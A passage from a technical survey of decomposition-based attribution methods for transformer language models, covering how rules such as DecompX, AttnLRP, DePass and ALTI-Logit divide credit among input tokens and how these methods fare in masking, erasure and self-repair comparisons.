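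The tangent rule also gives the same token scores as gradient × input when the contribution vectors are followed to a single logit and the gradient is taken with the attention weights and standard deviations held constant. This follows from the chain rule, since every other step is linear.

Mickus and Vázquez applied the tangent rule to translation models, with one vector for the source text, one for the words already translated and one for the biases. They measured the relative length of each vector and its angle to the total. These values could differ more between training runs on the same translation task than between models trained for different tasks. An explanation based on these values may therefore describe one particular model better than it describes how similar models translate.

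#### Giving credit for attention

Hsu and colleagues' contextual decomposition divides the queries, keys and values into the part from the chosen tokens, written $\beta$, and the rest, instead of freezing attention. It computes raw scores and attention weights from the $\beta$ parts alone, then multiplies those weights by the $\beta$ part of the values. All other terms count as the rest, including every product that mixes chosen tokens with others.

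Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) works in the opposite direction, starting with a logit and passing it back through the network. It divides each neuron's share among its inputs in proportion to what they supplied. Arras, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models*, class Ali and colleagues' method as a version of LRP and describe a later variant, AttnLRP, that does not freeze the attention weights. AttnLRP splits the credit for each product of an attention weight and a value equally between the two. It passes the weight's half back through the softmax by gradient × input, and on to the queries and keys.

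The table applies these rules to the head with the cue word.

| Rule | Cue | First word | Second word | Assigned to no word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen attention | 0 | 0.982 | −0.018 | 0 |
| Contextual decomposition, one word at a time | 0 | 0.500 | −0.500 | 0.964 |
| AttnLRP | 0.035 | 0.526 | −0.009 | 0.411 |

Contextual decomposition assigns zero to the cue alone, because a query without a matching key produces no score. It assigns 0.982 to the cue and the first word together, compared with 0.5 to the first word alone. The method can therefore reveal a joint effect, but only if the user chooses the right group of words.

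AttnLRP gives the cue only a little credit because the softmax is close to its limit, where a slight change in the raw score barely changes the weights. Removing the cue, however, would change them a lot. Some of the output also can't be credited to any word. Arras and colleagues explain that the softmax produces positive weights even when all its inputs are zero, so part of its output acts like a bias.

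According to Arras and colleagues, the AttnLRP paper reported better results than with the frozen version. That supports giving queries and keys some credit, but dividing credit equally is as much a convention as AbsDot is.

### Large language models

Many recent models use a gated feed-forward network, which multiplies two vectors entry by entry. One of them, the gate, has first passed through an activation function. As in attention, the output therefore depends on a product of two quantities that both come from the tokens, and the ratio rule alone doesn't determine how to divide that product. *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models* (2025) holds the gate's activation and other non-linear terms constant, and finds that open-weight models then become almost exactly linear for a given input. As with frozen attention, this method gives a token no credit for its effect on the gate.

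DePass also freezes attention, together with the output of every neuron in the feed-forward network. It then divides that output among the tokens by a softmax. If token $k$ supplies $a_k$ to the neuron's input, its share of the output is

$$\frac{e^{a_k}}{\sum_m e^{a_m}}$$

The shares add up to 1, so the parts still add up to the model's own vectors, but these shares mean something very different from the ratio rule's. For the earlier ReLU neuron, with inputs of 3 and −2 and an output of 1, the ratio rule gives shares of 3 and −2, while the softmax gives 0.993 and 0.007. The token that lowered the neuron's output therefore gets a small positive share instead of a negative one.

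Even a token that supplies nothing gets a share, because $e^0=1$. If one token supplies 3 and 100 others supply 0, the first gets only 17 per cent of the neuron's output and the others share the remaining 83 per cent. Their combined share grows with the length of the text.

The softmax rule's scores also depend on how a word is split into tokens. In one example from Hong and colleagues, the two pieces of "Catalonia" score 6.16 and 1.27, a total of 7.43, but the word scores 6.38 when treated as one unit from the start. Without the biases, the ratio rule would give the same total either way, because it multiplies all parts of an entry by the same number.

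Still, the softmax rule did best in Hong and colleagues' own comparison. They gave Llama-2-7B factual prompts such as "Audible.com is owned by" and measured the percentage fall in the probability of the correct answer.

| Rule for dividing a neuron's output | Top 10% of tokens masked (higher is better) | Only top 50% kept (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 80.8 | 81.6 |
| Inputs shifted to be non-negative, then divided by their sum | 64.8 | 87.7 |
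| Linear share of the activation | 59.4 | 92.3 |

Hong and colleagues describe the rule as heuristic and don't explain why it works. One possible reason is that softmax shares stay between 0 and 1, while linear shares can become large and cancel each other out. The comparison covers only one model and one dataset of short prompts, where idle tokens receive little credit. It does show that we can't choose between the three rules by checking for an exact sum, since all of them are supposed to reproduce the same total.

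#### Reading a direction inside the model

Vectors can be compared with any direction in any layer, which is a practical advantage over a table of scores. Hong and colleagues used this to find misleading text. They trained linear classifiers to recognise untruthful prompts from a model's internal vectors, then gave the model questions preceded by a false statement. An earlier method, TACS, masks the tokens whose own vectors the classifiers flag. DePass instead traces the flagged vectors back to the input tokens that contributed most to them, and masks the same number of those tokens.

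On a set of factual questions, Llama-2-7B answered 57.5 per cent correctly without the false statement and 10.2 per cent with it. Masking raised the second figure to 25.7 per cent with TACS and 43.1 per cent with DePass. DePass also did better than TACS on these questions with the other five models, including one with 70 billion parameters. On TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, DePass did better with the four Llama models but worse with both Qwen2 models.

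These results support the idea that an internal vector's position is a poor guide to where its content came from, as expected once attention has mixed information from different words. They don't test the softmax rule separately, because the experiment didn't repeat the masking with other ways of dividing a neuron's output.

### Memory and running time

A model normally stores one vector per position, but propagation needs one for every pair of position and input token. With $N$ tokens and $d$ coordinates, the storage for a layer grows from $Nd$ numbers to $N^2d$. For 1,000 tokens in Llama-2-7B, whose vectors have 4,096 coordinates, this raises storage from about 8 megabytes to 8 gigabytes at two bytes per number. In a model that reads from left to right, nearly half of these vectors are zero, so a program can save nearly half the memory by not storing them.

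Modarressi and colleagues say they did not test GPT-2 or T5 because their resources were limited. Oh and Schuler, who used a model with about 125 million parameters, note that their decomposition takes more compute than the ordinary computation because it breaks up matrix multiplications that software packages have optimised. Hong and colleagues say they have to process the parts one group at a time because memory is limited, which takes longer when the analysis is more detailed.

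Propagation can still be much faster than removing parts of a model one by one. Hong and colleagues timed both approaches for scoring all the neurons in one feed-forward layer:

| Model | Neurons | Removing one at a time | DePass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 11,008 | 321 s | 7.2 s |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 8,192 | 235 s | 2.9 s |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 8,192 | 135 s | 2.2 s |

The gain is between 44 and 81 times for neurons, but a prompt usually has far fewer tokens than a layer has neurons. Removing tokens one at a time would therefore take fewer runs than removing neurons, so the advantage could be much smaller.

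A backward pass takes less computation if one only needs the token scores for a single logit. LRP with frozen attention applies the ratio rule in reverse, so it gives the same token scores as DecompX without bias sharing, apart from the effect of a small constant that LRP programs add to avoid dividing by zero. It carries one set of scores back through the network instead of carrying $N$ vectors forward at every position. Forward propagation is worth the extra computation when one wants the vectors themselves, or scores for many outputs and internal directions at once.

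Another way to reduce the computation is to analyse a smaller model. *FRUGALPROMPT* (Raiyan, Ishmam and colleagues, 2025) runs DecompX or GlobEnc on a BERT model with 110 million parameters, deletes the lowest-scoring tokens from a prompt and gives the rest to a large language model. BERT can read only 512 tokens at a time, so longer prompts are split into chunks. The scores explain what BERT computed, not how the larger model reached its answer.

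## Reading contributions as class scores and logits

Vector propagation splits the classification token's final vector into one vector per input token. To get a score for each token, one can take its vector's length or add up the vector's coordinates. Modarressi and colleagues object that such scores leave out the classification head, the last step before the decision.

### Replacing the classification head

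If we replace the head and keep the encoder, the model's predictions may change. The vectors that enter the head stay the same, and so do their lengths and coordinate sums. Distance scores don't change either, because they depend only on these vectors and their total.

The table shows the results of applying three heads to the three-token example. The first head is the original rule, which subtracts the second coordinate from the first. The second head reverses the subtraction, and the third head uses only the second coordinate.

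| Token | Norm | Coordinate sum | ALTI share | Original head | Reversed head | Second coordinate only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (3, 3) | 4.24 | 6 | 0.75 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| B (2, 0) | 2.00 | 2 | 0.25 | 2 | −2 | 0 |
| C (−1.5, 0) | 1.50 | −1.5 | 0 | −1.5 | 1.5 | 0 |
| Decision score | | | | 0.5 | −0.5 | 3 |

Reversing the head reverses the decision. B now lowers the score and C raises it, but their norms, sums and distance shares don't change. With the third head, only A matters. Ranking by norm puts A first in all three cases, which is correct only for the third head.

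People rarely swap heads on a finished classifier, but one encoder can serve several heads, for example one that detects sentiment and one that detects topic. Norm scores would then give the same explanation for both answers. When the encoder and head are trained together, the encoder may learn to place most of each vector along directions that the head uses. Norms would then be more informative, though they still couldn't show which class a token supports. In Modarressi and colleagues' erasure tests, leaving the head out of the explanation did more harm than leaving out the feed-forward networks or the biases.

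### From the final vector to a class score

BERT's head has two layers. The pooler multiplies the classification token's vector by a matrix, adds a bias and applies the function tanh, which squeezes every entry into the range from −1 to 1. The classifier then computes one logit per class:

$$y_c=\tanh(x_{\text{CLS}}W_{\text{pool}}+b_{\text{pool}})\cdot w_c+b_c$$

DecompX treats the head like another feed-forward network. Let $v_k$ be token $k$'s part of $x_{\text{CLS}}$, and let $q_k=v_kW_{\text{pool}}+\omega_kb_{\text{pool}}$ be its part of the input to tanh, including its share of the bias. These parts add up to $s$. The ratio rule gives every token the same multiplier for each entry, so

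$$\theta=\frac{\tanh(s)}{s},\qquad y_{c\leftarrow k}=(\theta\odot q_k)\cdot w_c+\omega_k b_c$$

Because the bias shares add up to 1, summing over the tokens gives the model's own logit:

$$\sum_k y_{c\leftarrow k}=(\theta\odot s)\cdot w_c+b_c=\tanh(s)\cdot w_c+b_c=y_c$$

The number $y_{c\leftarrow k}$ is the prediction-based score of token $k$ for class $c$. Without the biases, it is the dot product of $v_k$ with a single vector, $W_{\text{pool}}(\theta\odot w_c)$, which has the same role as the decision weights in the three-token example. This vector depends on the text through $\theta$, so equal contribution vectors can receive different scores in different reviews.

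A token's share can differ from the effect of removing it, as in any feed-forward network. Suppose two tokens supply 4 and −1 to one entry of the pooler. The output is tanh(3) = 0.995, and the ratio rule gives the tokens shares of 1.33 and −0.33. Removing the second token would raise the output by only 0.004, to tanh(4) = 0.999, because tanh is almost flat there.

The exact sum also depends on holding the attention weights constant. *Layer-wise Target Propagation*, which approximates the softmax with linear steps, reports an average normalised gap of 0.73 between the sum of its scores and the logit, compared with 1.01 for gradient × input.

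### One score per class

The head returns a separate list of token scores for each class. Modarressi and colleagues illustrate this with an example from MNLI, where the model decides whether the first sentence entails the second, contradicts it or does neither. The model predicted entailment, and GlobEnc and ALTI both gave weight to the words "or bolted". According to DecompX, however, these words mattered to the contradiction score and had little effect on entailment.

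The same approach works for models with other kinds of head. For instance, a question-answering model has one output for the start of the answer and another for its end, and a token can have a separate score for each output.

However, a token that contributes only to a losing class can still affect the prediction, because the softmax computes each class's probability from all the logits. Suppose the logits are 3 for entailment, 0 for neutral and 1 for contradiction, and a token contributed 2 to contradiction and nothing to the others. The probability of entailment is 0.84. Without the token's contribution, the logit for contradiction would be −1 and the probability of entailment would be 0.94. The token therefore lowered the probability of entailment by 9 percentage points, even though its score for entailment is 0. To explain why the model chose entailment over contradiction, we need the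 difference between the token's scores for those two classes.

### Next-token logits

In a generative model, the unembedding matrix takes the place of the classification head. The logit of a word $w$ is the dot product of the final vector with the matrix's column for that word, $U_w$. If we hold the standard deviation in the final normalisation constant, we can fold the normalisation into $U_w$. Because the final vector is a sum, the dot product of any term with $U_w$ is the amount that term adds to the logit. This is called direct logit attribution when the terms are the outputs of attention heads or other components.

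Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions*, turned this into a method for scoring input tokens. Let $T^l_{t,j}$ be the vector that the attention block in layer $l$ adds at the final position $t$ from position $j$. Its contribution to the logit is

$$\delta^l_j=T^l_{t,j}\cdot U_w$$

If every position still represented its own word, we could add up $\delta^l_j$ over the layers and take the total as word $j$'s score. The paper calls this version Logit. But the vectors at these positions already mix information from several words. ALTI-Logit therefore divides each contribution among the input tokens, using a table $M^{l-1}$ of the share that each token $s$ has in each position below layer $l$:

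$$\text{score}_w(s)=\sum_l\sum_j\delta^l_j\,M^{l-1}_{j,s}$$

In the paper's example, two positions add 10 and 4 to the logit of "time". The word "upon" makes up half of the first position's vector and a quarter of the second's, so its score is 10 × ½ + 4 × ¼ = 6.

#### The step that still uses rollout

The shares in $M$ are ALTI's distance shares, which rollout multiplies from layer to layer. ALTI-Logit therefore uses full vectors to measure the last step, from an attention block to the logit, but uses one number per pair of tokens to trace each position back to the input. This tracing still has the problems of rollout.

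In the earlier example with "plot" and "superb", the next step uses only what came from "superb", but ALTI-Logit would still give "plot" three quarters of the credit. The shares are also never negative, so a position gives all the words in its vector scores of the same sign, even if one word had the opposite effect from the others.

ALTI-Logit's token scores also leave out what the feed-forward networks add to the logit. Ferrando and colleagues studied those additions separately and found a neuron in a GPT-2 model that favours singular nouns after "this" or "that", such as "movie" over "movies" after "William described this". ALTI-Logit doesn't attribute any of that neuron's effect to the word "this". Propagating vectors through the whole model, as DePass does for large language models, would avoid both problems but use more memory.

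### Comparing two candidate words

Ferrando and colleagues tested their scores in a contrastive form that Yin and Neubig had proposed in 2022. It asks why the model preferred a word $w$ to an alternative $f$, and subtracts one score from the other:

$$\text{score}_{w-f}(s)=\text{score}_w(s)-\text{score}_f(s)$$

A word that raises both logits equally gets zero. The difference between two logits also has a simple meaning in terms of probabilities, since

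$$\ln\frac{p_w}{p_f}=y_w-y_f$$

A contrastive score is therefore a token's contribution to the log-odds of one word over the other. For example, a score of 0.69 doubles the odds.

The tests used sentences with one grammatical and one ungrammatical continuation. After "A report about the Impressionists", the model should give "has" a higher probability than "have", and the evidence is the word "report". Another task used the earlier gift sentences, which end with the recipient's name. Ferrando and colleagues ranked the words of each sentence by their scores and recorded 1 divided by the rank of the highest-ranked evidence word, so a perfect result is 1. The table gives averages for GPT-2 small. "Erasure" removes one word at a time and measures the change in the model's output, and "gradient norm" is the L1 norm of the gradient.

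| Task | Average distance to evidence | Random | Erasure | Gradient norm | Logit | ALTI-Logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nine grammar datasets, average | 2.6 | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.55 | 0.73 | 0.74 |
| – noun after "this" or "these" | 1 | 0.46 | 0.35 | 0.36 | 0.74 | 0.65 |
| – "also" after "even" | 3.2 | 0.60 | 0.66 | 0.79 | 0.45 | 0.42 |
| – verb after a distracting noun | 3.9 | 0.49 | 0.56 | 0.62 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
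| Four further verb datasets, average | 12.2 | 0.28 | 0.41 | 0.45 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Name of the recipient | 14.9 | 0.25 | 0.87 | 0.86 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

ALTI-Logit came first or tied for first on 8 of the 14 datasets in both GPT-2 small and GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion parameters). Results on the other models, including versions of OPT and BLOOM, also favoured the two logit-based methods overall. But in GPT-2 small, both methods did worse than random scores on sentences with "even", while the gradient norm did best.

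Comparing the last two columns shows what the rollout step adds. Rollout made almost no difference on average across the nine grammar datasets, because it helped with some and hurt with others. It helped most when the evidence was far from the prediction and hurt when the evidence was the word just before it, probably because rollout moved some of that word's credit to earlier words.

This tests plausibility, since it compares the scores with a grammatical rule instead of with the effect of changing the model or the text. A model could get the verb right by other means. Ferrando and colleagues also found that the evidence words contributed less when the model preferred the wrong continuation. That is partly true by construction, because these contributions are terms in the logit difference that determines which continuation the model prefers. They recommend the method as a debugging tool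 to use alongside others, and advise against treating its scores as definitive explanations.

#### The same vectors, scored three ways

Ferrando and colleagues also applied the logit score to word alignment in translation. For each word of the reference translation, they measured how much each source position added to that word's logit in a single layer. The table gives the alignment error rate in the best layer of a German–English model, where lower is better.

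| Score | Error rate |
|---|---|
| Attention weight | 48.6 |
| Vector length | 41.4 |
| Distance to the block's output | 38.8 |
| Contribution to the reference word's logit | 26.0 |

Every row except the first starts from the same vectors, and most of the improvement came from measuring contributions to a particular word. A length or distance is the same whichever word we want to explain, so it can't help when the model would have chosen a different translation from the reference. The result supports the argument about the head, although the evaluation again relies on human alignments.

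### A logit is not a probability

A token that adds the same amount to every logit has no effect on the probabilities, however high its class scores are. The size of these scores is also arbitrary, because adding a fixed vector $u$ to every column of the unembedding matrix shifts token $k$'s score for every word by $v_k\cdot u$ without changing any probability.

One remedy is to subtract the average logit over the whole vocabulary. The score then uses $U_w-\bar U$ in place of $U_w$, where $\bar U$ is the average column. If the coordinates in the three-token example are the logits of two classes, this gives:

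| Token | Raw scores | Centred scores | First class minus second |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3, 3 | 0, 0 | 0 |
| B | 2, 0 | 1, −1 | 2 |
| C | −1.5, 0 | −0.75, 0.75 | −1.5 |

With two classes, centred and contrastive scores give the same ranking, but with a large vocabulary they can differ. For example, a word in the prompt "A report about the Impressionists" might raise the logits of all verbs equally. Its centred score for "has" would be high, because most words in the vocabulary aren't verbs, but its contrastive score for "has" against "have" would be zero.

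Neither form splits the probability itself into contributions. The same change in a logit changes the probability much less when the probability is already close to 0 or 1. With two classes, raising the logit difference from 0 to 2 raises the probability from 0.50 to 0.88, while raising it from 7 to 9 adds less than 0.001. Erasure tests that measure probabilities can therefore show almost no change even when they remove a large logit contribution.

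*Layer-wise Target Propagation* reports that stopping at the logits makes its method miss attention heads that suppress an answer, such as the "negative name movers" that lower the correct name's logit in the gift task. This seems to be a limit of that method more than of logits in general, since Ferrando and colleagues' contrastive scores for single heads in GPT-2 small do show these heads counting against the correct name.

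### The implicit baseline

Prediction-based scores add up to the logit, so they measure each token against a contribution of zero. No real word in that position would contribute exactly zero. Suppose B contributes 2 to the decision and a typical word in its place would contribute 3. B's positive score suggests that it supports the decision, but replacing it with a typical word would raise the decision score from 0.5 to 1.5 if the other contributions stayed the same.

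Integrated gradients requires the user to choose a baseline explicitly. With prediction-based scores, one could subtract a token's average contribution over suitable alternative texts. Centring the logits doesn't provide this comparison between texts, because it only compares classes for one text.

### When later layers erase a contribution

Direct logit attribution has another weakness when people apply it to components in the middle of a model. It multiplies an intermediate output by the unembedding matrix as if later layers did not change that output. Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023), in *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, found a head for which this assumption is badly wrong.

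The head is in the first layer of GELU-4L, a four-layer language model. Its output stays almost unchanged in the residual stream until the third layer, where six of the eight heads write roughly the opposite vector and remove about 91 per cent of it. To confirm that these heads respond to the first-layer head, Janiak and colleagues removed its output from the vectors used to compute their values. After the third layer's attention block, 91 per cent of the output then remained, compared with 12 per cent normally.

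Direct logit attribution counts what the first head writes and what the erasing heads remove as separate contributions. Over 30 training texts, the two contributions had a correlation of −0.70, and the erasing heads cancelled on average about 61 per cent of the first head's apparent effect on the choice between the top two words.

Janiak and colleagues then chose four tokens that the first head's output appeared to favour, and wrote prompts for which each was the model's top prediction. One prompt was "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the", which the model completed with "bottom". According to direct logit attribution, the first head favoured "bottom" over "top". But its score stayed about the same when it received unrelated text instead, so the head couldn't have been using the prompt to choose the word. The scores of four other high-scoring heads changed greatly in the same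 test.

This is also a baseline problem, because subtracting the head's average contribution over other texts would have removed most of its score. The evidence comes from one head in one small model, and Janiak and colleagues chose the tokens to expose the failure. They recommend testing varied prompts with different correct answers and checking the scores by replacing a component's activations.

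Token scores from full vector propagation are less vulnerable to erasure. If a later head copies a token's contribution with the opposite sign, the copy is attributed to the same token, so the token's score is the net amount left in the final vector. ALTI-Logit also counts what attention heads remove, to the extent that its rollout shares are accurate, but it doesn't count what feed-forward networks remove.

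That omission could matter. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found in *The Hydra Effect* that late feed-forward layers in a 7-billion-parameter model often lower the logit of the most likely word. These layers lowered it less when an attention layer that promoted the word was disabled, so the reduction is at least partly a response to that attention layer's output.

### When later layers compensate

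McGrath and colleagues compared two measures of a layer's importance on 1,209 factual prompts. The direct effect is the layer's own contribution to the top word's centred logit. The total effect is the change in that logit when the layer's output is replaced with its output from a different prompt and all later layers are recomputed. In most layers the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, which is unexpected because the replacement also deprives later layers of information. The two measures were poorly correlated except near the end of the model.

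Besides the weaker erasure, they found that disabling one attention layer sometimes made a later one contribute more. They named this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grew new heads. In the middle layers, the two responses together restored about 70 per cent of the lost logit.

Erasure and compensation can look identical in a removal experiment, as this invented example shows. In both cases the first component has a direct score of 1, and removing it lowers the logit by 0.3.

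| | First component | Later component | Logit | Later component after removal | Logit after removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erasure | 1 | −0.7 | 0.3 | 0 | 0 |
| Compensation | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.7 | 0.7 |

With erasure, the direct score overstates the first component's effect. With compensation, the direct score correctly describes the original computation, in which the component supplied the whole logit, but the removal experiment understates that contribution. A disagreement between the two measures therefore doesn't show which one is wrong.

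In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) studied single attention heads on ordinary text in several families of models. They define self-repair as the part of a head's direct effect that the logit doesn't lose when the head is removed. If a head adds 0.5 to a logit and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.3. Many heads in later layers showed self-repair, but the amount varied widely between tokens. Sometimes the correct word's logit rose after the removal.

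Part of the repair comes from the final normalisation. Removing a head usually makes the residual vector shorter, so normalisation divides by a smaller number and enlarges everything that remains. If $S$ and $S'$ are the divisors before and after removal, and the head's direct effect falls from $D$ to zero, then with no other response the logit $y$ changes by

$$\Big(\frac{S}{S'}-1\Big)y-\frac{S}{S'}D$$

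For a logit of 15, a direct effect of 0.5 and a ratio of 1.02, the logit changes by 0.30 − 0.51 = −0.21, less than half the direct effect. Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation makes up for around 30 per cent of a head's direct effect on average, though they consider this only a rough guide. Contribution vectors hold the normalisation divisor constant, so they can't predict how the logit will change.

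Another problem with removal as a standard is that it can put the model in a state that no text would produce. Rushing and Nanda suspect that some self-repair is a by-product of this. They recommend avoiding zero vectors as replacements, or holding the normalisation constant during the experiment.

These experiments removed components, but input tokens can also substitute for one another. Modarressi and colleagues give the example "The movie was great and amusing", where removing either adjective alone may not change the predicted sentiment. Their prediction-based scores could be high for both adjectives without either score being wrong about the original computation.

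### Counting the components behind a prediction

Recent papers differ on how many components direct logit attribution finds. *Explaining the Explainer* (2026) applied it to a transformer that produces mathematical formulas and found larger sets of components than it did by replacing activations. The paper also points out that any cut-off for including a component is arbitrary.

Oskin (2026) argues in *Through the Looking Glass* that counts of the components needed to explain a prediction are large because they ignore the signs of the contributions. The paper splits the centred logit among single feed-forward neurons and attention channels in 18 language models. If one adds up absolute contributions, explaining a prediction takes between 3,000 and 200,000 components. But the contributions against the predicted word were typically about seven times the net total, so most of what this method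 counts cancels out. Measured against the net total, the same predictions needed only dozens of components, and in the paper's main model, 53 components accounted for 90 per cent of a prediction.

However, signed counting can itself make the number of components small. Suppose eight components add 1 each and seven subtract 1 each. The net total is 1, so any one of the eight accounts for all of it, although nothing distinguishes it from the other seven that add 1. Oskin's experiments provide stronger evidence than the count. In his main model, eight selected components were enough to produce the same word when he set all the other neurons and attention channels at that position to zero. Eight random components were never enough in 115 predictions. The experiment left the other positions intact, so it shows how few components can complete the answer at the last position, given everything the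 model had already computed from the earlier words.

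## What the comparisons show and do not show

Modarressi and colleagues tested DecompX by masking tokens in order of their scores. They used BERT-base models fine-tuned for sentiment (SST-2), inference between two sentences (MNLI), hate speech detection (HateXplain) and deciding whether a sentence answers a question (QNLI). The table gives the AOPC (higher is better) when the highest-ranked tokens are masked first, averaged over the shares of tokens masked.

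| Method | SST-2 | MNLI | QNLI | HateXplain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GlobEnc | 0.307 | 0.498 | 0.342 | 0.401 |
| GlobEnc with feed-forward blocks | 0.326 | 0.533 | 0.354 | 0.406 |
| ALTI | 0.416 | 0.515 | 0.355 | 0.469 |
| Gradient × input | 0.310 | 0.544 | 0.366 | 0.433 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.340 | 0.579 | 0.381 | 0.445 |
| DecompX | 0.627 | 0.703 | 0.453 | 0.612 |

DecompX came first on every dataset, beating the next best method by between 0.072 (QNLI) and 0.211 (SST-2). It also came first when Modarressi and colleagues masked the lowest-ranked tokens, which should leave the prediction intact. When they kept only the top tenth of the tokens in SST-2, accuracy fell from 92.9 per cent by 2.6 points with DecompX, 7.3 points with the next best vector-based method and 15.6 points with the best gradient method.

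These differences are large, but DecompX differs from GlobEnc in several ways at once. DecompX includes the feed-forward networks and the biases, carries vectors through the layers instead of multiplying scores, and ends with the classification head.

### What each part adds

Modarressi and colleagues removed one part at a time and repeated the test. When they removed the head, they ranked tokens by the length of their final contribution vectors.

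| Version of DecompX | SST-2 | MNLI | QNLI | HateXplain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 0.627 | 0.703 | 0.453 | 0.612 |
| Without biases | 0.635 | 0.705 | 0.437 | 0.615 |
| Without feed-forward networks | 0.494 | 0.601 | 0.452 | 0.546 |
| Without the head (norm score) | 0.288 | 0.591 | 0.380 | 0.435 |

Leaving out the biases made the results very slightly better on three datasets and slightly worse on QNLI. Modarressi and colleagues claim that including the biases gives a correct zero point and sensible weights for special tokens, but the test can't detect either benefit because it uses only the ranking of the tokens and never masks special ones.

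The feed-forward networks mattered on three datasets but not on QNLI, where leaving them out lowered the AOPC by only 0.001. Leaving out the head lowered the AOPC the most on all four datasets, although on MNLI leaving out the feed-forward networks lowered it almost as much.

The last row also compares vector propagation with rollout fairly directly, because GlobEnc with feed-forward blocks also uses norms. Propagation did better by 0.058 on MNLI, 0.026 on QNLI and 0.029 on HateXplain, but worse by 0.038 on SST-2. On average it did better by 0.019, whereas replacing the norm with the head's class scores adds 0.175.

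Modarressi and colleagues conclude from their comparison with GlobEnc that combining scores between layers loses information. The cancellation example proves that this can happen, but in these tests the loss made little difference as long as the method took a norm at the end. The norms of propagated vectors did worse than integrated gradients on every dataset except MNLI. They also did worse than ALTI on SST-2 and HateXplain, even though ALTI uses rollout and ignores the feed-forward networks.

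Propagation may still be essential to DecompX's success, because the head takes vectors as input and a rollout table contains only numbers. Even without the feed-forward networks, DecompX's class scores beat every competing method on all four datasets. The ablation therefore supports the combination of propagation and prediction-based scores much better than it supports propagation alone.

### Sign and class disappear together

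Removing the head makes the scores independent of the class and also removes their sign. Modarressi and colleagues report no run that ranks tokens by the absolute value of their class scores, which would remove the sign but keep the dependence on the class.

The three-token example shows why this matters. Suppose that masking a token only removes its contribution to the decision score, which starts at 0.5. We mask one token, then two, and average the two drops in the score.

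| Ranking by | Order of masking | Score after one | Score after two | Average drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signed contribution | B, A, C | −1.5 | −1.5 | 2 |
| Absolute contribution | B, C, A | −1.5 | 0 | 1.25 |
| Norm | A, B, C | 0.5 | −1.5 | 1 |

The absolute ranking correctly puts both influential tokens, B and C, ahead of A, which contributes nothing. It still gets a lower AOPC than the signed ranking because masking C raises the model's score again. In any model that adds up independent contributions, masking the largest positive ones first gives the greatest possible drop at every step. A signed ranking can therefore get a higher AOPC than an unsigned one that identifies the influential tokens equally well.

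The accuracy results suggest that sign mattered on SST-2. The dataset has two classes of roughly equal size, so a model with no evidence would be right about half the time. When DecompX chose the tokens to mask, accuracy averaged 40.8 per cent. The remaining words must often have pointed to the wrong label, as expected if masking removes the tokens that support a label and leaves those that oppose it. None of the other methods brought accuracy below 57 per cent.

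We can't tell how much of the 0.339 gain on SST-2 comes from sign and how much from measuring the vectors along the direction that the head uses. *Explanation Regularisation through the Lens of Attributions* (2024), which examines training that steers a model's attributions, doesn't separate the two either. It uses DecompX with and without the head, but only the version with the head has signs.

#### The gradient baselines

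The comparison with gradient methods has the same problem. Modarressi and colleagues reduced each token's gradient vector to its L2 norm, so they compared a signed method only with unsigned ones. This choice may still be fair, since Bastings and colleagues found that, for BERT, norms located planted shortcuts much better than signed sums did.

Layer-wise relevance propagation with frozen attention would be a fairer gradient-based method to compare against. Its token scores nearly match those of DecompX without biases, so it should also reach about 0.635 on SST-2. The results therefore show only that signed scores from one particular set of splitting rules beat unsigned scores from ordinary gradients, not that carrying vectors forwards gives better explanations than a backward pass.

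Modarressi and colleagues may also have used too few steps for integrated gradients. Their step size was 0.1, or about ten steps, whereas *NormXLogit* (2024), which proposes another attribution method, generally used 50. More steps might improve the method's results, though Bastings and colleagues' results with a zero baseline hardly depended on the number of steps.

### Masked text and retrained models

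A heavily masked text is an unusual input, so the probability can fall because the text is strange as well as because evidence is missing. Every method masks the same share of tokens, so the number of masks can't explain DecompX's lead, but their positions might explain some of it. Masking "plot", "acting" and "superb" in the earlier review leaves a grammatical frame, while masking "the", "but" and "is" breaks up the sentence. The model may react differently to these two texts for reasons unrelated to which words it relied on in the original review.

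A second test avoids this problem by training a new BERT model on the selected tokens. Modarressi and colleagues kept the top 20 per cent of tokens for single-sentence tasks and the top 40 per cent for two-sentence tasks. The table gives the new model's performance, where higher is better.

| Method | SST-2 | MNLI | QNLI | HateXplain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GlobEnc | 72.36 | 70.43 | 84.00 | 56.50 |
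| ALTI | 88.30 | 74.24 | 85.69 | 64.67 |
| Integrated gradients | 64.56 | 73.94 | 86.27 | 64.46 |
| DecompX | 92.20 | 80.95 | 89.84 | 66.34 |

DecompX did best again, but it led ALTI on HateXplain by less than 2 points. This test also favours signed scores, because the selection can reveal the original model's answer. If that model classifies the earlier review as positive, a signed ranking keeps "superb" and drops "drags", while an unsigned one may keep both. The signed selection is then easier for the new model to classify, whether or not "drags" influenced the original decision.

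### The dispute over Value Zeroing

Erasure tests can give conflicting results for the same method. In *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers*, Value Zeroing matched the effects of blanking out single words better than any other score. But it did badly when Modarressi and colleagues masked growing shares of the text given to RoBERTa models for SST-2 and MNLI. They blame its use of rollout. They also criticise the blank-out test, because removing one word at a time can miss words that substitute for each other, such as the adjectives in "The movie was great and amusing".

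Let $f(D)$ be the fall in the predicted label's probability when we remove the set of words $D$. The interaction between two words $a$ and $b$ is

$$\Delta_{ab}=f(\{a,b\})-f(\{a\})-f(\{b\})$$

Suppose each adjective adds 4 to the log-odds of "positive" and the rest of the sentence adds −1. The probability is 0.999 with both adjectives, 0.953 with one and 0.269 with neither. Removing either adjective lowers the probability by 0.05, but removing both lowers it by 0.73, so the interaction is about 0.64.

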